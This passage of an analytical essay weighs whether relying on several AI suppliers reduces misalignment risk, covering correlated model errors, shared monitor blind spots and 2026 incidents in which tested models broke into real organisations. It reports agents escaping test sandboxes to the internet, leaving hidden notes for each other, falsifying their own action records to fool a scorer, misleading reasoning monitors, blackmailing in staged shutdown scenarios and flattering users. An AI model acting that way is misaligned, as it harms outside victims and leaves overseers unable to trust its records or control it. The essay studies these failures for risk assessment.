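Most of the improvement in their figures came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures, while the other programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members failed on each one. Comparison worked well against a program with unusual faults but did nothing about the faults that recurred most often across programs.

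### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Studies of language models find a similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

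Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on the first leaderboard sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. When a model from Google and one from Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who bought from both companies might have been using models with a common origin without knowing it.

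Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and when the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error. But if two models make the same real mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, whatever the cause.

The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, so its effect on comparing their answers also depends on how often that happens. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, each model is wrong on half of the questions that the other gets wrong, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

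| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 18.7% | 12% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 3% |
| Share of one model's errors that comparison reveals | 97% | 70% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

When two models' errors overlap, an answer they agree on is still more reliable than one model's answer alone, which is wrong 10% of the time. But it is about eight times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent. The models also disagree less often, so a customer who judges pairs by how often they disagree would think the pair with overlapping errors was better.

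Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. It takes the agreement observed between two models, subtracts what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the most that this difference could be:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

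If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues applied a version of this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more among more capable models.

The overlap also affects models that grade other models. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate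 than themselves, because a judge cannot recognise a correct answer that it would have got wrong. A weaker model from a second supplier may therefore be a poor check on a stronger one.

Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured mistakes of fact and reasoning, which are only weak evidence about a model's goals. Two models could miss the same chemistry question and still differ greatly in how readily they deceive.

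### Whether training methods fail for the same reasons

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come closer to the question of goals. They examine which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. They do this because using several safeguards adds little protection if they all fail together, just as using several suppliers adds little if they share a flaw.

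Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the usual way of training models. People rate a model's answers, another AI system rates them, or a weaker supervisor provides the examples from which a stronger model learns. Dung and Mai argue that all three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

- AI capabilities become very high or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
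- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Other techniques, such as debate and representation engineering, differ more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. This could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not affect it, but a model that became deceptive early might trick it. The two complement each other well, but six of the seven techniques, including these two, could fail if good behaviour does not carry over to new situations.

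It seems, then, that two suppliers who rely on the same cheap techniques may produce models that are misaligned for the same reason. A customer who wants an effective check should look for a supplier with a different training method, but most customers have little way of finding out how a model was trained. A shared weakness does not always produce the same misalignment, though. Two models that both learned to deceive could have different goals and act differently, so comparing their behavior might still expose them. Dung and Mai's analysis is also theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

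### Why similar monitors reach a limit

A customer might use several AI systems to watch for dangerous actions by the systems that do the work. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model such a group of monitors in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, adding monitors improves detection only up to a limit, for much the same reason that holding more correlated shares cannot remove all of a portfolio's variance.

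Suppose each monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions, and 8 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot that all the monitors share.

| Monitors | All miss the action, independent | All miss the action, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8.0% |

Adding more monitors of the same kind after the second helps very little. Pairing the first monitor, which misses 20% of dangerous actions, with one that misses 40% for unrelated reasons would also bring the joint miss rate down to 8%. So a mediocre monitor from a truly different lineage can help as much as any number of similar ones.

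The figures in Nagaraj and Lee's model are illustrative too, and nobody has measured the floor for real monitors. Their conclusion that no amount of monitoring can lower the chance of an irreversible disaster follows from their assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. If a customer can hold such actions until a monitor has checked them, monitoring reduces the risk.

A blind spot that monitors share is hard to notice from their reports, because none of the monitors raises an alarm. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. This helps people decide which cases to examine, but good monitors would also agree with each other.

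### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Developers can also test a rival's models directly. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to make the testing easier.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to talk out of their safeguards than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more facts. In tests for scheming, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

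Anthropic's tests exposed different weaknesses. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, while o3 was the most robust. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single team can explore every useful test idea.

The exercise seems to have widened the range of tests more than it revealed unknown faults. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that the most novel tests covered areas such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. Neither company found serious misalignment in the other's models. However, OpenAI tested Claude through the public interface, so it had much the same access as the one team that failed to find the planted goal in the experiment by Marks and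 colleagues.

OpenAI also warned against comparing the scores closely. It had built one of the tests from prompts that had worked against its own models, which partly explains why the Claude models did better on it. Customers also can't count on rivals to keep cooperating. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, although Techzine reports that both companies said this was unrelated to the testing.

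A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot, and described cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The team had earlier found that models from across the industry would blackmail a user in a staged scenario to avoid being shut down. Comparing those models only with each other could have made blackmail look normal, but the researchers recognised the fault because they judged the models by a human standard.

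### Knowing which system is wrong

When two systems disagree, the customer still has to find out which one is at fault. Some older systems avoid this problem. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that controls the slats and flaps on the wings. It disconnects if the outputs of its two programs differ by more than a set amount, and backup procedures then allow a safe landing. On a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree.

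These responses work because the aircraft and the railway have a safe state to fall back on. A customer who stops using both AI suppliers after a disagreement loses the substitute that made it easier to stop using one of them. If the customer guesses which system is faulty, it will drop the wrong one half of the time. In the example at the start, comparison would then have to expose about two thirds of the misaligned systems that audits miss, instead of one third.

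When two systems disagree, a third can break the tie, but it may have the same fault as the system that is wrong. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, whenever two programs in a group made the same circle mistake and the third did not, the two outvoted the correct program.

If two suppliers' systems disagree over a calculation or a piece of code, a competent person can often tell which is right. AuditBench found that auditors struggle most with working out what to suspect, and a disagreement at least gives them a specific case to examine.

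Comparing systems is a harder way to find faults in questions of judgement, because two sound systems can reasonably differ. The Claude models' refusals and o3's readier answers, for example, may simply reflect different choices about what a model should do when it is unsure. If one model's policy advice is consistently friendlier to Russia than another's, the first may have a hidden loyalty like the one planted in AuditBench, or the second may be biased against Russia. Comparing their advice would not show which.

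## How long misbehaviour went unnoticed in the 2026 incidents

Evidence from the summer of 2026 indicates how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed when nobody has planned a search for it, such as an audit or comparison. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' computers, and in most cases their developers did not find out for months.

All the cases came from tests of hacking ability. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, testers invent a company, hide a piece of information on one of its machines and ask the model to break in and fetch it. The test machines are not supposed to have an internet connection. Developers turn off the safeguards that stop released models from hacking, to find out what the model could do without them.

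Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers three of the company's four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the database of a real company that had the same name as the evaluation's fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines ran it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

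*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. Meta confirmed to Osmonbekov that it had a similar case (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched an invented company's name. OpenAI also reports a far larger case in July, in which agents under test in its research environment exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then took control of parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

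### The delays

The table also includes tests by AISI, which had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Supplier | Incident | Discovery | Who found it, and how | Delay | Public |
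|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (early Opus 4.6) | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting records for an outside reviewer | 6–8 months | 9 September |
| Anthropic (earliest of the other three) | April | 24 July | Anthropic, by searching records of past tests | 12–16 weeks | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July | Irregular, the testing firm, told Google | 8–13 weeks | 18 September |
| Meta | May | Late July | Irregular told Meta | 8–13 weeks | 6 August |
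| OpenAI (website) | May | 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI | 8–13 weeks | 4 August |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in | 7–9 days | 21 July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI's tests) | From 25 July | 28 July | AISI, whose monitoring picked up unusual data transfers | Up to 3 days | 4 August |

The ranges allow for incidents that the developers dated only to the month. The May dates for Meta and the OpenAI website come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which gives May for all four suppliers' cases. May cannot be right for Anthropic's January and April incidents, so the delays for Meta and the OpenAI website are approximate.

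In every incident in the table, the misbehaviour was discovered only after it had done harm. The harm was limited, but if it had been irreparable, none of these discoveries would have counted towards d. Some also took longer than the three months or so that testers could spend in the earlier example. The table leaves out misbehaviour that nobody has found yet, so it probably understates the usual delay.

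Customers found out even later, because they learn of an incident only when someone publishes it. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of its cases at the end of July and decided they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

### How one discovery led to the others

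On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity in a hacking test, but nobody yet connected it with the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI staff connected their agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Until the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face did not know whose system was responsible for the break-in, and OpenAI, though aware that its agents were misbehaving, did not know what they had done outside the company.

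OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, and it found three incidents within a day. On 27 July it told Irregular, which had built the tests, and by the end of the month Irregular had notified the other developers. All four suppliers learned what their models had done within about two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement. They did not have four independent chances of noticing, and if Hugging Face had missed the break-in, the older incidents might have stayed unknown much longer.

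This sequence is also a good argument for having several developers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which exposed a fault that also affected OpenAI, Google and Meta. But the benefit came from developers publishing their failures, and customers with one supplier benefited as much as customers with four.

Few of the victims could have reported the incidents, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package within about an hour, which limited the harm, but Anthropic learned that its model was responsible only when it searched its own records.

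OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its agents had been leaving notes for each other in a service that supplied them with software packages, and had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out. Most of the delay therefore came after people had seen something wrong, because they did not recognise how serious it was.

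Anthropic was slow to notice the misbehaviour because its monitoring had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those built by other firms, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the evaluation records. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, told Fortune of the developers: "I am taken aback by how long it took them to detect this."

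Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agents it used to pick out those runs had overlooked a group that also had access, and the January incident was in that group. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

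Misbehaviour in AISI's tests went unnoticed for three days, the shortest time in the table, but it had already done harm by then. AISI's staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. They were watching live network traffic, while Anthropic was reading old records.

AISI's case also points to a small risk that exists only when several suppliers' systems are at work. GPT-5.6 Sol misused an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another developer's agent had left the token in public view through its own misbehaviour.

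### Why changing supplier would not have helped

A customer who switched suppliers after each disclosure would have left OpenAI for Anthropic on 21 July, Anthropic for Meta on 30 July, and Meta for Google on 6 August. Incidents at each new supplier then became public, after nine days at Anthropic, a week at Meta and six weeks at Google. Google had known about its incidents throughout those six weeks, so its silence in August was not evidence that its models behaved better. The same is true of developers that have disclosed nothing since.

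One reason for the overlap is that the suppliers shared a tester. Irregular, a security firm that builds hacking exercises for AI developers, confirmed that the break-ins its tests had caused at all four companies were part of the same issue. CTech reports that Irregular traced them to a single scenario, in which its engineers chose a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. That explanation fits the attacks on the website by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but not all of Anthropic's cases, which Anthropic says involved different scenarios. In all of these cases, the tests had an internet connection that nobody had intended. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how the tests should run.

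Constantin concludes from this that the incidents are mainly about how a contractor was managed, since one faulty test environment is much less alarming than four developers separately losing control of their models. This is partly right, because the only known cases involving Google's and Meta's models happened in Irregular's tests and could largely reflect that firm's mistake. But the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own environment, and AISI ran its own tests, so models from OpenAI and Anthropic also attacked outsiders where Irregular had no part.

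The suppliers may therefore have shared two faults, one in the checking and one in the models. Developers often reward models for completing tasks during training, and a model can learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded. OpenAI calls this a common problem and says it had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks open to cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. Anthropic's later investigation found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, so a shared training fault is plausible but unproven.

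Customers who judge their suppliers' independence by counting lineages should also ask who tests each supplier. If the same firm tests them all, one mistake in its set-up can give false reassurance about every supplier at once. In this case, sharing a tester also helped, because Irregular could warn all its clients within days of learning about the fault.

### From operational failure to misalignment

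It took 47 days from the discovery of the first three incidents for Anthropic to call the models' behaviour misaligned. On 30 July, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and it thought they had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On 31 August, it named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. In the assessment it published on 9 September, it called the behaviour misaligned and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

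The two problems were recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the attack, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time during the attack itself.

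Anthropic also re-ran parts of the attack with stronger hints that the internet was real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, it said the target might be real in 88% of runs with the hints, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This was partly because the misbehaviour was rare. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor who read 10,000 similar runs would have had a 35% chance of seeing at least one.

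The behaviour was common in the right conditions. When Anthropic later built a copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, so two attempts would have had about a 96% chance of exposing it. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. As in AuditBench, the hard part was thinking of what to test.

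### What became possible once the behaviour was known

In the same copy of the exercise, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. So once testers knew what to look for, they could rank models, and customers worried about this behaviour had a reason to prefer some to others. Being able to choose this way makes variety useful. But the two better models came from the same supplier as the worst one, so a customer could have switched to a better model without a second supplier.

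A rate of 30% is still high. If a model met five such situations and its behaviour in each was independent, it would have an 83% chance of doing harm at least once. For Mythos 5, the chance passes 99% by the third situation. The later models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm real targets. But recognising tests could also have made them look better than they are.

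Rankings based on the incidents themselves are much weaker. Google's model seems to compare well because it stopped once it realised that it had reached real companies, while Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. But three incidents at Google are too few to rule out that its model stopped by luck. Anthropic's unreleased research model also stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued on most attempts when Anthropic re-ran the attack from intermediate points. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck.

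Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. This is more useful to customers than a ranking, because they can state clearly what a system is allowed to touch. Reminders become less effective after a few steps, though. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted systems was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

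### Whether tests with the safeguards off are a fair guide

Anthropic and OpenAI both stress that the models were running without the protections that customers get. Anthropic says the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them. It also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. CyberScoop quotes Irregular's view that the models mostly believed they were in simulations.

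These are good reasons not to treat the delays as estimates for a bank's customer service system. They are less reassuring about misalignment in general, because hacking filters would not detect a system that quietly corrupted research or gave slanted advice. Testers also had more reason than most customers to watch closely, since they were running powerful models with the safeguards removed, but the misbehaviour still went unnoticed for months.

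A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that read it. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on the records, they caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably and are probably the best reason to expect shorter delays in future.

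Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence in its own cases, which makes them examples of open misbehaviour. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of looking, so a customer or developer could raise d considerably for this sort of misbehaviour just by reading the records. A system that was hiding its misbehaviour could take far longer to find than any case in the table.

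The evidence on openness is somewhat mixed. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 partway through whether it might be causing real harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when promised that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified passages. The agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no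 case where they aimed to deceive people, but developers rely on the same records to find misbehaviour.

Nobody outside Anthropic has yet published a comparable investigation of its four incidents. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an initial eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. METR has published other work on Anthropic since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. For now, the conclusion that Claude concealed nothing rests on Anthropic's own analysis, which changed substantially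 between July and September.

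## Checking whether a system can be withdrawn in time

The worked example used illustrative values for w, the chance that customers withdraw a misaligned system in time. It set w to 0.3 for a sole supplier and 0.95 where a working substitute exists. Several real withdrawals since 2025 give some idea of how realistic those values are.

A withdrawal can fail at several points. Someone must have the authority to stop the system and decide to use it. The shutdown must then work and reach every copy that could do the harm. Something else must take over the work, or customers will resist the withdrawal or demand the system back. Suppose the people in charge act on 70% of true findings, the shutdown reaches every copy 90% of the time, and it comes soon enough 95% of the time. Each step looks fairly dependable, but together they give a w of about 0.6, just below the minimum at which a second supplier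 could reduce the risk in the worked example.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary.

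Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios reports that users lost access by about 10pm, nine hours after the ultimatum and less than five after the directive.

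The directive barred foreign nationals from both models wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but it didn't order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its older models running.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and on other companies' cloud platforms soon after. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the episode the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

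The case is good evidence that a supplier can switch off a hosted model within hours. Such a model runs on computers that the supplier or its cloud partners operate, so one company can end its use everywhere. Anthropic did so for a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The Fable 5 case is much weaker evidence about the other steps. Nobody had shown that the model had the wrong goals. The complaint was that people could misuse it, and even that was disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report at the company's request, also told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion. An official replied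 that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. The withdrawal was fast partly because the government was willing to act on thin evidence, and a government like that will also withdraw sound systems.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Mythos 5 returned to use. About a month later, it attacked real people and organisations in AISI's tests. The government had withdrawn the model for a different reason and allowed it back once that reason was gone. Withdrawing a model quickly does little to protect against misalignment if the people ordering the withdrawal are looking for other problems.

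The June suspension was also an easy case for customers. *Total Recall*, by the business research firm Forrester, points out that the models were only days old and most companies had not yet built anything important on them. The suspension therefore did not test whether a government would switch off a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year.

### What users moved to

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many suppliers' models. The paper's figures cover the week of the suspension and the last full week before access returned.

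| Supplier | Share of traffic, 9–15 June | Share of traffic, 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% |

The largest gain went to Z.ai, a Chinese developer that announced its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, four days into the suspension. The analysis concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, but the figures can't quite show this because they record each supplier's total, not where users went. GLM-5.2 was also new and cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would probably have grown anyway. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, because most of its customers were still using its older models.

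Still, the suspension seems to have pushed some users towards GLM. Chen and Soni (2026), reporting for Reuters, cite experts who thought the restrictions on Anthropic, together with a delayed OpenAI release, had increased demand for GLM around the world. One analyst expected companies to send GLM part of their work while keeping their American suppliers.

GLM-5.2 has open weights, so anyone can download the model files and run them, and nobody can turn the model off. Users who switched to it had been using a model that its supplier could turn off in an evening. If customers respond to withdrawals by switching to open-weight models, each withdrawal lowers w for whatever they use next.

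### The Pentagon's seven months

The same company's models took far longer to leave the US military. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that the order allowed six months for a phase-out. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) attributes this to how widely military and national security systems already relied on Claude.

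The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American reports that the switch is slow because staff have to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. A specialist told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

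The department had aimed to finish moving off Anthropic's tools by the end of August, but missed that date because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved by 10 September, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering. Michael said that Maven, the system the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier, and he called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

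The BBC's report came 220 days after the order. Some of that time was a choice, since the dispute was over contract terms and nobody in government was saying that Claude was about to do something terrible. In a real emergency, the Pentagon could have cut Claude off sooner and gone without it. But it called Claude a danger to national security and still kept using it in a war because it had no replacement ready, which is what a low w for a sole supplier means in practice.

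The withdrawal may also have been incomplete. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentioned reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency, part of the same department, to use Mythos in cyber operations. A customer that withdraws a system has to find every use of it and overrule everyone who wants an exception.

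### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025 comes closest to a withdrawal for misalignment. On 25 April the company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT, which made the model flatter users excessively, praise bad ideas and encourage people in their anger and doubts. By OpenAI's account, the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

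Here the developer had the authority to withdraw the update, decided over a weekend, and could go back to the model as it had been a few days earlier, so no customer needed a second supplier. However, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because other tests and early users' reactions were favourable. A developer that responds quickly to an outcry can therefore still be slow to act on an earlier warning.

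OpenAI reversed its next withdrawal of GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were upset, some because they had grown attached to the model, and within about a day OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt. The August removal was not for safety, so OpenAI had little reason to resist the users. A company with evidence of hidden misalignment would presumably hold out longer, but its users would be just as attached, and only a few specialists might be able to assess the evidence.

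A misaligned system could make this worse without an elaborate plan. People become attached to systems that please them, and the flattering update shows that a system can learn to please people in ways its developer did not want. So the fault itself may lead people to oppose removing the system.

### After the summer break-ins

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers. None of the four developers appears to have withdrawn a released model because of it. They mainly responded by investigating and by changing how they run and monitor tests. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5 in September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but no customer was using it yet.

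This response is defensible because the incidents happened in tests without the protections that customers get, and changing those conditions was a sensible remedy if they caused the danger. But by 9 September Anthropic itself was calling the behaviour misaligned. In June, a government chose to act on a disputed jailbreak, and all users lost access to Mythos 5 within a day. A series of attacks on real targets that summer did not lead to the same withdrawal because no government chose to act.

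The decision to withdraw a system may therefore limit w more than the engineering does. If the people in charge act on only three quarters of true findings, whether there is one supplier or two, the break-even d in the worked example rises from 0.61 to about 0.81.

### Weights that nobody can recall

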